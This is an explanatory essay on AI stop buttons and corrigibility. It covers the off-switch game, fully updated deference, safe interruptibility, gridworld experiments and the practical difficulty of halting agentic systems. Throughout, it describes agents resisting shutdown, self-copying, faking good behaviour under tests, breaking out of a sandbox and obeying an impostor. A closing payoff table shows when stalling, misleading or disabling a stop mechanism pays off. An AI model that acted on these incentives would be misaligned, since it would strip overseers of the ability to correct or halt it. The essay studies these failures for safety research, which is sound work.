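Perez compares four kinds of stop, each with a typical case. The last case is agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement.

| Typical case | What can people stop? | Who may do it? | On what evidence? | Whose knowledge counts? |
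|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger in plain sight | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Limits that standards and licences set in advance | Certified experts and regulators |
| Railway | A train, in coordination with the rest of the network | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and act | Signals that rule books define for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
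| Agentic AI | Parts of the system, while other parts may keep running | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement, on evidence that the system could corrupt | Split between developer, deployer and user |

The escalator comes closest to Miles's robot, since it has a red button that anyone can press. But it stops in two ways. An ordinary stop slows it gradually so that riders keep their footing, while the emergency button stops it immediately and can injure them.

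A chemical plant has no safe equivalent of the stop button. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and an abrupt halt can release them all at once, which may cause the accident the operators wanted to avoid. They have to shut the plant down step by step until it reaches a safe state, in which they can leave it without further harm.

On a railway, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so the passenger alarm on current trains works differently depending on where the train is. Pulling it at a platform applies the brakes, but pulling it in a tunnel or on open track only alerts the driver, who can stop immediately or continue to a platform where people can get off safely.

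This arrangement failed at Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, when a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. Perez stresses that the alarm worked as designed and that the passengers used it properly. But nobody told them that their signal had got through.

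These cases are strong evidence against a binary effect but much weaker evidence against a binary signal. A plant's automatic shutdown starts when a reading crosses a limit, and at any moment the reading either has crossed it or has not. Engineers also use shutdown terms more flexibly than Perez's criticism suggests. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a hard stop, which ends all of an agent's activity at once, and a soft stop, which suspends one troublesome task and lets users resume it later. In policy, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of which "levels" of pressing an international off switch would suit different degrees of political will.

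Defenders of the scenario can accept that stopping an agent is complicated and still model it as a single button press, because "shutdown" in their models can stand for any sequence the designers choose, however long. Thorstad speaks of a shutdown request, which does not require a button. This is a good reply as far as the agent's incentives go, but it overlooks that an AI agent, unlike a reactor, may have to help carry out its own shutdown. As Perez notes, a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to deal with each of them. The agent may have the only full record of them. An orderly stop could then depend on the agent's cooperation, which would give it more opportunities to interfere than if people could simply unplug it.

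### Beyond complying and fighting

The objection that the machine can only comply or fight fits short retellings of the scenario better than the scenario itself. In Miles's own version, the robot sometimes presses the button itself, provokes its owner into pressing it, or behaves well only while someone is watching. Thornley counts a digital agent that copies itself to new servers as resisting shutdown, even though it doesn't fight anyone.

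Perez describes two failures that are harder to fit into the thought experiment. In one, an ordinary assistant may drift beyond its task by small steps, each of which looks reasonable. No single step justifies a stop, so nobody orders one, and the assistant has no order to obey or resist. He thinks such drift is more common in realistic settings, and cites a test of harmless everyday scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent motives for misbehaviour.

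An agent may also obey the wrong person. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Miles's story leaves out this kind of failure because only the owner ever reaches for the button, so complying is always right.

A defender could answer that corrigibility concerns only how an agent responds to its overseers, and that drift and impersonation are separate problems. This is convincing for drift, because people would need to monitor for it even in an agent that never interfered with its button. It is less convincing for impersonation, because an agent that can't tell its overseers from strangers can't reliably defer to its overseers. Designers need to answer Perez's question about authority before they can say what an obedient agent would do.

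### When the button comes too late

Arnold and Scheutz, who work on human-robot interaction at Tufts University, were responding to technical proposals for a "big red button". One of these, by Mark Riedl, would divert a misbehaving robot into a simulated world without the robot being able to tell. Arnold and Scheutz grant for the sake of argument that such buttons work, but object that the proposals do not specify when anyone should press one. If people wait for the system to misbehave, it may already have done a lot of damage. To press the button earlier, they need some way to predict the misbehaviour, which the button doesn't provide.

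They give the example of a self-driving car that has to slow down for pedestrians waiting at junctions. As the car adapts to reach its destinations sooner, it unlearns how to recognise people who are standing still and starts to speed through junctions. The car never interferes with its off switch, but by the time anyone has a reason to press it, the learning that made the car dangerous has already happened.

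Arnold and Scheutz propose testing AI systems continually while they work. Each system would run inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. The system could neither see nor alter the layer beneath the virtual machine, called the ethical core. From time to time, the core would adjust a simulation of the system's surroundings until it produced the same sensor readings as the real ones. The core would then copy the system and start the copy in the simulation while the original kept working.

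Next, the core would put the copy in a situation where one response was clearly right. If the copy passed, the core would shut it down and the original would continue. If the copy failed, the core would stop both. The core could end the copy immediately, but the original might be a robot halfway through a movement, so the core would freeze the original only once a small shutdown program was ready to take over its sensors and motors. That program would then bring the robot to a state where it could be turned off safely.

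Suppose a rescue robot earns credit for reporting the location of wounded people after an earthquake, and works out that it can report more if it wounds healthy people. The core might catch the copy doing this in simulation before the original had hurt anybody. Because only the copy would have committed the offence, the original could not connect the shutdown with anything it had done itself, so it could not learn which actions to hide.

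Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing a test does not guarantee that a system is ethical. The simulated situations have to resemble the ones the system will face and be just as difficult ethically, which they expect to be harder than keeping the test secret. Matching the simulation to the world takes time and may limit when tests can run. They don't yet have a way to judge harms that build up slowly, or to divide responsibility among several connected systems. They would rather verify a system whose rules people can read, and they offer the ethical core for systems that people can't inspect this way.

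The most serious weakness is that the copy might recognise the test. If it does and behaves well, the original keeps running, probably with the same ability to recognise tests. Arnold and Scheutz argue that faking would be difficult however intelligent the system was, because a computer can generate a moral problem together with its answer much more easily than it can find the answer from the problem alone. But a system that knows what its testers want and can recognise a test can give the right answer there and act differently elsewhere. Perez notes that the models in shutdown experiments often suspect that somebody is testing them. Miles's reason for rejecting a secret button therefore also applies to a secret test.

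The ethical core also keeps the off switch. It moves the decision earlier and takes it out of the owner's hands, but a failed test still usually leads to a shutdown. Arnold and Scheutz accept a red button as one form of back-up, which is all its defenders need. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines agents that learn their goals from people, reads the button of Soares and colleagues as a last resort for a system that has already refused a correction. It calls for a small, simple shutdown module, ideally with rigorously verifiable code, that would work even if the programmers had made large errors elsewhere in the system. A last resort is meant to come late, so the objection counts against relying on the button alone but not against keeping one.

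### Why people wait

Newman's essay is about the people who would have to press the button. He wrote it soon after the board of the AI company OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Newman compares the episode to pressing a red button that works and then giving in to pressure to unpress it.

He argues that an all-or-nothing button makes people wait too long to press it. Shutting down a widely used AI system would hurt particular people, such as customers and shareholders, who would object loudly, while the benefit, protection from an uncertain danger, would be spread over everyone on Earth. There is always another analysis to wait for, so each delay looks reasonable, and someone eventually has to decide in a hurry. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad because moving it indoors would have delayed the schedule. By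 the time a hurricane was clearly coming, it was too late to move it.

If a pause would prevent the same disaster as a full shutdown at a lower cost, a company can justify it on weaker evidence and so act earlier. Suppose a full shutdown costs the company 100 and would prevent a disaster costing 5,000. A company that weighs these costs against each other should shut the system down once it thinks the disaster is more than 2 percent likely. If a pause costing 5 would also prevent the disaster, the company should pause once it thinks the likelihood is above 0.1 percent.

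But people do not always stop, even when they would lose little by doing so. Pilots on an unstable approach to a runway are supposed to break off the landing and go around, which usually takes only some extra time and fuel. According to Perez, they do so in only about 3 percent of cases. Another remedy is to make pausing the default when nobody decides. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a procedure at OpenAI in which staff have to pause an agent's suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

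The stop-button scenario leaves out hesitation, because the owner lunges for the button as soon as the baby is in danger. A defender could rightly say that hesitation is a human weakness that no change to the robot would cure, but it makes the robot's incentive to avoid shutdown more dangerous. If the owner is already looking for a reason to wait, the robot can keep running by supplying one, without blocking the button.

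Newman's *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* recommends that engineers make it possible to shut a system down quickly and everywhere at once, and that the people responsible rehearse doing so. An independent body, probably part of government, would use clear criteria to decide when to act. Newman argues that even with these measures, "we can always shut it down" is an "extremely questionable safety plan".

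### Many machines and many overseers

Newman also asks what it would take to switch off GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, if an engineer found it secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have to turn off ChatGPT and several other services, which might mean dozens of separate systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft ran its own copies, so it would have to act too, and both companies probably had experimental copies that nobody had catalogued. A system that is switched off also doesn't always stay off. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because users had learned to make it produce offensive messages, then accidentally turned it back on a week later.

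Shutdown is even harder when agents pass work to other agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises guidance that treats shutdown as ending a single entity, because an agent may already have delegated tasks and handed out access keys. Stopping that agent does not stop the others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that overseers be able to stop single actions as well as whole runs. They would also track every process an agent has started elsewhere and have a safe way to resume the work if the interruption proves unnecessary.

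Even a complete halt may leave the harm in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people and other systems may already have acted on the AI system's output. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover.

The person who sees the danger may also be unable to act. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account on the system. Like Miles's tea drinker, the child can see the danger, but the child has no button to press.

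*Can't we just unplug it?* describes six properties, all matters of degree, that make a system harder to unplug. A system may gain power faster than people can react (rapidity) or without their noticing the danger (imperceptibility). It may have no single point of failure, so that people would have to find and disable many parts (robustness). People may rely on it so much that removing it would hurt them, which gives them a reason to oppose the attempt (dependence). It may be able to protect itself through weapons, hacking, propaganda or the law (defence), or it may copy itself and grow (expansionism). Enough of any one of these properties can make a system very hard to unplug.

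Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to build in rapidity, robustness and dependence. Software engineers already plan how to keep a service running if somebody cuts a machine's power. A system can therefore become very hard to stop even without a goal that shutdown would frustrate. The stop-button scenario leaves out this possibility because the robot is the only obstacle between the owner and the button.

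The post does not treat this as a refutation. It separates the mechanics of unplugging a system from the system's motives for avoiding it, and recommends Miles on the motives. It also connects the two, since a system that does better by staying on has an incentive to acquire these properties. The scenario's single moment can also be defended formally, because *The Oversight Game* (2025) derives a one-shot off-switch game as a special case of a model in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask for oversight.

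### What a train cannot do

The best argument for keeping the simple scenario comes from Perez himself. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. A capable AI agent can work out how people would stop it and act to prevent them. Perez treats this as the feature that sets agentic AI apart from escalators, plants and railways, and he uses Thornley's theorems to explain it. He found very few cases of it in a database of AI incidents. Someone who studied only the many ways of stopping a train would never come across this problem, but Miles's example of a robot with one button shows it.

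Perez proposes putting the stop where the agent cannot reach it. He distinguishes an AI model from the program that runs it. When a model outputs a request to send an email, the email goes out only if a program with access to the account sends it. People can stop that program by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. If this works, they do not need the model to accept being stopped.

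This approach works only while the controls hold, however, and they failed in Perez's own leading example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent with a reason to avoid being stopped also has a reason to look for gaps in such controls. Replacing one button with a range of pauses, restrictions and permissions gives people more ways to intervene, but also more controls to protect.

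## Models in which stopping carries information or is routine

In two formal models from 2016, the year before Miles's video, a machine can do more than comply with shutdown or fight it. In the off-switch game, a robot can ask a human before it acts and learn something from the answer about what the human wants. In the theory of safe interruptibility, people stop a learning agent many times, and it resumes work each time.

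### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that, unlike Miles's, treats a human's attempt to switch it off as evidence of what the human wants. The robot tries to do whatever is best for a particular human but is unsure what that is. The human knows but can't write it down correctly for the robot. The robot can learn from a press of the off switch because the human has a reason for pressing it, whereas it would learn nothing about what the human wants if lightning cut the power.

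The robot has some action in mind and moves first. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, for instance by disabling the switch. This yields U, the value of the action to the human.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell the human what it would like to do and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the human is rational, which here means pressing the switch exactly when the action would do more harm than good. The expected values are then

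Act = E[U]

Switch off = 0

Wait = E[max(U, 0)]

The value of max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

A tea robot finds an object in its path and doesn't know whether its owner cares about the object. Going straight ahead is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, so acting yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Switching off yields 0. Waiting for the owner to decide yields 7 on average, because the owner lets the robot go ahead in the good case and stops it in the bad one. The robot therefore gains 6 over acting immediately if it leaves the switch alone and lets the owner decide. It also has no reason to press the switch itself, as it might if shutdown were worth as much as tea.

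Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem in decision theory, which holds that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off on average. Miles offered the approach as a possible solution to his own puzzle in his follow-up video, *Stop Button Solution?*

### When the robot stops asking

A robot has less to gain by asking if it expects its owner to make mistakes. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice 20 percent of the time. Waiting then yields 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, still well above the 1 from acting. But if the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is worth 10, acting yields 9.7 and waiting only 7.88, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

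| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Owner's error rate | Act | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 70% | 20% | 1 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 20% | 9.7 | 0 | 7.88 |

If the owner errs half the time, the press carries no information and the robot does better to act without asking. If the owner errs 20 percent of the time, the robot asks only if it thinks the chance of harm is above one in nine.

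This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation applies to a robot that is wrongly confident or that underestimates its owner's judgment.

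For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the incentive to wait, Δ, which is how much better waiting is than the best alternative:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's best guess at the value of the action, and σ² is the variance of its beliefs about that value, which measures its uncertainty. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] is how sharply, on average, the human's willingness to let the action proceed rises with its true value. Uncertainty favours waiting only to the extent that the human's choices reflect what is actually good. If the robot has no uncertainty, waiting has no benefit to offset the harm of a mistaken correction.

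In a simulated version of the game with many customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the facts. The loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because an underconfident robot picks the wrong one to propose. The researchers expect an incentive to accept oversight to be harder to create as the robot's decisions become more complex.

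The formula holds only for normally distributed beliefs, and to plot examples Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that people err less often as the stakes rise. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. They show that five numbers are enough to settle what the robot should do. If p is the chance that the action is good, g is the average gain when it is good and b is the average loss when it is bad, then

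Wait = p × r × g − (1 − p) × (1 − c) × b

where r is the chance that the human lets a good action through and c is the chance that the human stops a bad one.

Separating r from c shows, as a single error rate does not, that an owner who stops too much pushes this robot towards disabling its switch. Suppose a nervous owner stops 95 percent of bad actions but also 90 percent of good ones. Waiting then yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, less than the 1 from acting, so the robot has a reason to bypass the owner. An owner who never stops anything gives it no such reason, since waiting and acting both yield 1.

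An overseer who stops the robot too rarely causes a different problem, because the robot then does harm that the overseer has allowed. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) notes that deference works well only if people can judge when to stop an AI system and act on that judgement. He thinks neither is certain, since people may find the system hard to assess and may not want to give up its benefits. Wängberg and colleagues also mention decisions that come too fast for people, such as trading shares within milliseconds.

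### A robot with the wrong idea of what people want

In the off-switch game, the robot knows which facts about the human it is missing, and it interprets the human's choices correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, by the computer scientist Ryan Carey, examines what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action, always worth 1, and a risky one that is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error in the code makes the robot read the −50 as +54.

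The faulty robot expects to gain at least 2 from the risky action whatever the human wants. It therefore takes that action even when ordered to shut down, because nothing it could learn about the human would make stopping look better. This disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and subtracts 2.5 from the expected value of the game. The human can gain at most 2 in any case, so the game has a negative value however the human plays.

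Carey then has the programmers hard-code obedience, so that the robot always shuts down when told to. The human can now order the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot goes for the risky one, which yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if another route to the risky action avoids the places where the button works, the faulty robot takes it and the game has a negative value again. A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including the sound ones. Carey also tries a simple version of utility indifference, which works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off.

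Milli and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which the robot obeys orders for a trial period. Afterwards it acts on its own judgement only if its model of the human predicted those orders accurately. Carey describes a bug that defeats this. Suppose the software files two actions under one label, and the robot always performs the worse one. During the trial the human keeps ordering the better action, and the robot records a perfect prediction every time. After the trial it keeps choosing the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown orders while its check shows no fault.

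Carey accepts that the theorems hold when their assumptions do, but he objects that a last resort shouldn't depend on the reward function and the robot's starting beliefs being free of errors.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn what people want only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other ways of learning might disable the switch, learn what people want and then decide what to do. If the owner errs 20 percent of the time, waiting for the owner's decision yields 4.4, while disabling the switch first would yield 7 if the robot could work out the owner's wishes perfectly by itself.

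Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this into an argument against the whole approach, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its programmers try to shut it down and argue that it should let them because it isn't sure of the colour. The system asks what the colour is, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips. It had a reason to defer only while people knew something it still wanted to learn.

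A robot that ended up with a correct idea of people's wishes would do no harm this way. But one whose learning rule is slightly off could still have the wrong aim after taking in all the evidence. Such a robot could foresee that it will eventually have nothing left to learn, and would protect itself in advance.

Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game, replied to the post. He objected that the paperclip system starts out certain that people want paperclips of some colour, and that no sensible designer would give every other possibility zero probability. He also argued that small errors need not matter. If the system's aim were 0.1 percent worse for people than the true one, they would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He pointed out that gathering more information first is itself an action,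 so unless the system is already certain how people will respond, it should announce this action like any other and let them stop it.

Yudkowsky answered that the system can stop deferring without being certain, once it expects that further evidence would not be worth collecting. He also expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on an aim very far from what they value, rather than 0.1 percent away. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether a system could form a wrong model of people's wishes that no evidence would correct.

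Carey's sign error is a small example of such a model. The faulty robot starts with exactly the right beliefs about the human and still cannot learn to correct the mistake. Russell's first reply is therefore convincing against the paperclip example, which builds the failure in. But it doesn't deal with ordinary bugs, because broad starting beliefs about what people want don't help if the code reverses the answer.

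*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the comparison with free information. An AI agent might not value learning, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even an agent that does might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. The coin-tossing owner is the extreme case, since a robot that expects to learn nothing from a button press has no reason to wait for one.

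### What the human cannot see

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot with the right aim and a human who makes no reasoning errors, but drops the assumption that each sees everything that matters. According to *The Oversight Game*, this work shows that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown.

Suppose the tea robot can see that the thing in its path is an empty cardboard box, so going ahead is certainly worth 10. The owner, in the next room, hears a thump and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is the baby. For the owner, letting the robot go ahead is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, so it is rational to press the switch. The robot can work this out, so it expects to get 0 if it waits and 10 if it disables the switch. The robot is right here, but from the next room the owner cannot distinguish its behaviour from that of a robot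 that is wrong.

If the robot could show the owner the box, the two would agree. Agreement is more difficult to reach as the robot's reasons become harder to follow, so the case for deference is weakest where the robot knows much more than its overseer.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces uncertainty altogether with a strict ranking of the agent's values, in which no amount of success at a lower value can make up for a loss at a higher one. Under one of its definitions, the switch still works if the agent ends up off after it has waited and the human has answered "off". The human still has two answers, on and off.

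### Interruptions as part of the working day

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier developed utility indifference, consider a more everyday problem. A warehouse robot learns by reinforcement, meaning that it tries things out and comes to prefer whatever brings more reward. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains while the robot is outside, somebody switches it off and carries it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended to teach it this, and a cleverer robot might learn to disable the button instead.

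This is the problem of interruptibility. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) treats it as part of corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, an assumption Carey rejects, and ask only how to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns.

Their idea is to override the agent's behaviour for a while and leave what it observes unchanged. The agent's record then looks as if it had chosen the other behaviour itself. An interruption scheme has three parts:

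- I is a function that gives each situation a number between 0 and 1, depending on whether it calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff or when an operator has sent a stop signal.
- θ is a limit on how likely an interruption is. It changes over time and has to rise towards 1.
- The interruption policy is what the agent does while the interruption lasts, such as stepping back from the cliff or standing still.

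At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its own policy otherwise. In symbols, if h is everything that has happened so far and π(a | h) is the chance that its own policy picks action a, the agent picks a with probability

θI(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θI(h)) π(a | h)

Orseau and Armstrong call the agent's own policy safely interruptible if it becomes as good as the best possible policy for the original task, despite having learned from a history full of interruptions. More exactly, for every choice of I and every interruption policy, there must be some schedule for θ, rising to 1, under which

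V* − V^π → 0

Here V* is the value of following the best policy from now on, and V^π is the value of following the agent's own policy. Both are calculated as if there will be no more interruptions. The agent should act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

An agent that takes interruptions into account fails this test. In one of their examples, each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, an agent can earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2, or stay in a safe corner and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8. If interruptions make it lose the second reward at least half the time, the first option is worth at most 1.75. An agent that plans for this stays in the corner, where nobody interrupts it, and forgoes the extra 0.2 it could earn without interruptions.

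### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of values, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s, and both adjust an entry after each step by moving it towards a target. If r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and γ says how much future rewards count, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest value of any action in s′)

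Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes next in s′)

Suppose an agent enters a corridor where walking on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, and people make it stand still half the time. Ignoring γ, Q-learning values entering the corridor at 10 because its update uses only the best available action. Sarsa's update uses the action the agent actually takes next, including forced stops, so its estimate settles at about 5. If a detour is worth 8, an agent trained with Q-learning still chooses the corridor, while one trained with Sarsa learns to take the detour.

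Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and meets some standard technical conditions. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. When the modified version updates its table, it uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong are unsure whether every learning algorithm can be repaired so easily, and give methods that search directly for a good policy as an example of a doubtful case.

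They also proved a weaker version of the result for an ideal agent that learns to behave well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown.

This approach requires a button that sometimes fails. θ is the chance that the agent obeys once people have pressed the button, not how often they press it. If interruptions always succeeded, an agent might never see what happens after the point where people stop it, and so could never learn the best policy. For Q-learning, one working schedule is θ = 1 − c ÷ √n, where n is how often the agent has been in that situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the button works 90 percent of the time after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable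 from the start but leaves fewer chances to explore. For the ideal agent, the proof uses θ = 1 − 1 ÷ log(t + 1) after t steps, which reaches 99 percent only after about 10⁴³ steps. The paper left open, among other questions, whether θ could rise faster.

In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison gave this dependence on a slow schedule as one reason for diverting the robot into a simulation instead. An emergency stop that works nine times out of ten would not pass a factory inspection. The theory fits routine interruptions during training better than it fits an owner pressing the button in an emergency.

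### The off-switch gridworld

A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues, including Orseau, tested the theory in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In their test, an agent has to cross a warehouse, laid out as a small grid, to reach a goal. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct path runs through a narrow corridor with an interruption square, which half the time holds the agent in place until the round ends at the 100-step limit. A button off to one side disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the walk longer.

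An agent that walks straight ahead scores about −100 half the time, so its average score is below −25. An agent that presses the button reaches the goal every time and loses only a few extra points. Pressing the button clearly earns the best score, but the designers wanted an agent that ignored it.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of the actions it actually takes, learned to press the button and disable the interruption. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow avoided this only after the team changed its code so that it learned from the action the interruption had forced on it rather than the one it had proposed. Whether an agent learns to disable the interruption therefore depends on both the algorithm and how the software records interruptions.

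Another board in the same collection shows a drawback of this indifference. The agent can collect a gold coin worth 50 and can drink some whisky on the way for another 5. The whisky makes it move at random most of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it learns the best plan for an agent that can carry out its plans, which is also why it ignores interruptions. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule learns to avoid the whisky.

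These agents learned from scratch on boards of at most ten squares by ten, with no concept of an off switch. The experiment confirms that the learning rule can determine whether an agent learns to disable its interruption, but it is poor evidence about systems that learn about off switches from human writing.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a more recent toy simulation that varies what the overseer does. The agent is a "child" that can permanently switch off its "mother", after which she no longer interrupts its reward. With the child's own reward set high, the child frequently switched her off in every run where she stopped it. Where she corrected it instead, the rate rounded to zero. There were only five runs of each kind, but the result suggests that how much the agent loses from an interruption matters as well as whether interruptions happen.

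### Harmful stops and several overseers

In the off-switch game, the human can allow the whole action or switch the robot off, but cannot allow only part of the action. Safe interruptibility is more flexible, since the interruption policy can be nearly anything. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an operator might borrow the robot for a job it would not normally do. Still, each scheme has only one interruption policy. The function I, which runs from 0 to 1, sets the chance of an interruption, not how mild or strong it is.

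In the off-switch game, being off is always worth 0, so a halt can't itself do damage. The game can be extended to include such damage. Suppose the tea robot is holding boiling water when it asks, and switching it off immediately would spill the water, for a loss of 15. A rational owner would still press the switch to prevent a loss of 20, so waiting is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. If the robot first puts the kettle down, which lowers the payoff by 1 whether or not the owner stops it, waiting is worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants therefore has a reason to prepare for being stopped.

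A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong saw this as a gap. They imagined an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m., or warn before stopping. Such an agent should arrange its tasks so that the interruption does little harm, and they thought this might need "a completely different solution". Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, adds that if interruptions have to be partly random, they cannot follow a fixed schedule.

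Both models have a single overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human for later, but it could matter under their numbers. Suppose any one of several people can switch the tea robot off, and each independently makes the wrong choice 20 percent of the time. With one such person, waiting yields 4.4. With nine, the chance that nobody stops a good action falls to about 13 percent and waiting yields 0.94, so the robot does better to disable the switch. Adding people who can stop the robot makes a harmful action less likely to get through, but also gives this robot more reason to bypass them all.

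*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to agents that learn alongside one another, where interrupting one can affect what the others learn. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a machine to respond only to the kinds of interruption its designers had specified, such as a digitally signed message, but they have no rule for what it should do if one authorised person signs an order to stop and another signs an order to carry on.

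## Whether adding milder stops removes the reason to resist

An agent has less reason to resist a stop that would lose it ten minutes' work than one that would lose it everything. Critics can therefore argue that the stop-button scenario exaggerates the danger because it includes only the harshest kind of stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build a range of interventions, from throttling (slowing an agent down) and pausing through isolation to full termination. But it warns that a capable agent may resist or get round shutdown, so it does not treat the milder options as a solution. Critics and defenders of the scenario differ mainly over whether a wider range of stops removes the reason to resist or only changes the form of resistance.

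### A worked case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent's task is worth 10 to it if nobody interferes, 7 if its overseer slows it down, 6 if the overseer pauses it and later lets it resume, and 0 if the overseer shuts it down. The agent can resist in three ways. Stalling, perhaps by asking for time to save its files, lowers its payoff by 1. Misleading the overseer about how the work is going lowers it by 2, and disabling the stop mechanism lowers it by 5. Each method always prevents interference, so the agent ends up with 9, 8 or 5, respectively.

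| Order | Obey | Stall | Mislead | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Pause | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Slow down | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

When an agent faces shutdown, disabling the mechanism, stalling and misleading all leave it better off than obeying. When it faces a pause or a slowdown, disabling the mechanism leaves it worse off than obeying, but stalling and misleading still leave it better off. Milder stops therefore remove the reason to resist only for methods that have large drawbacks for the agent.

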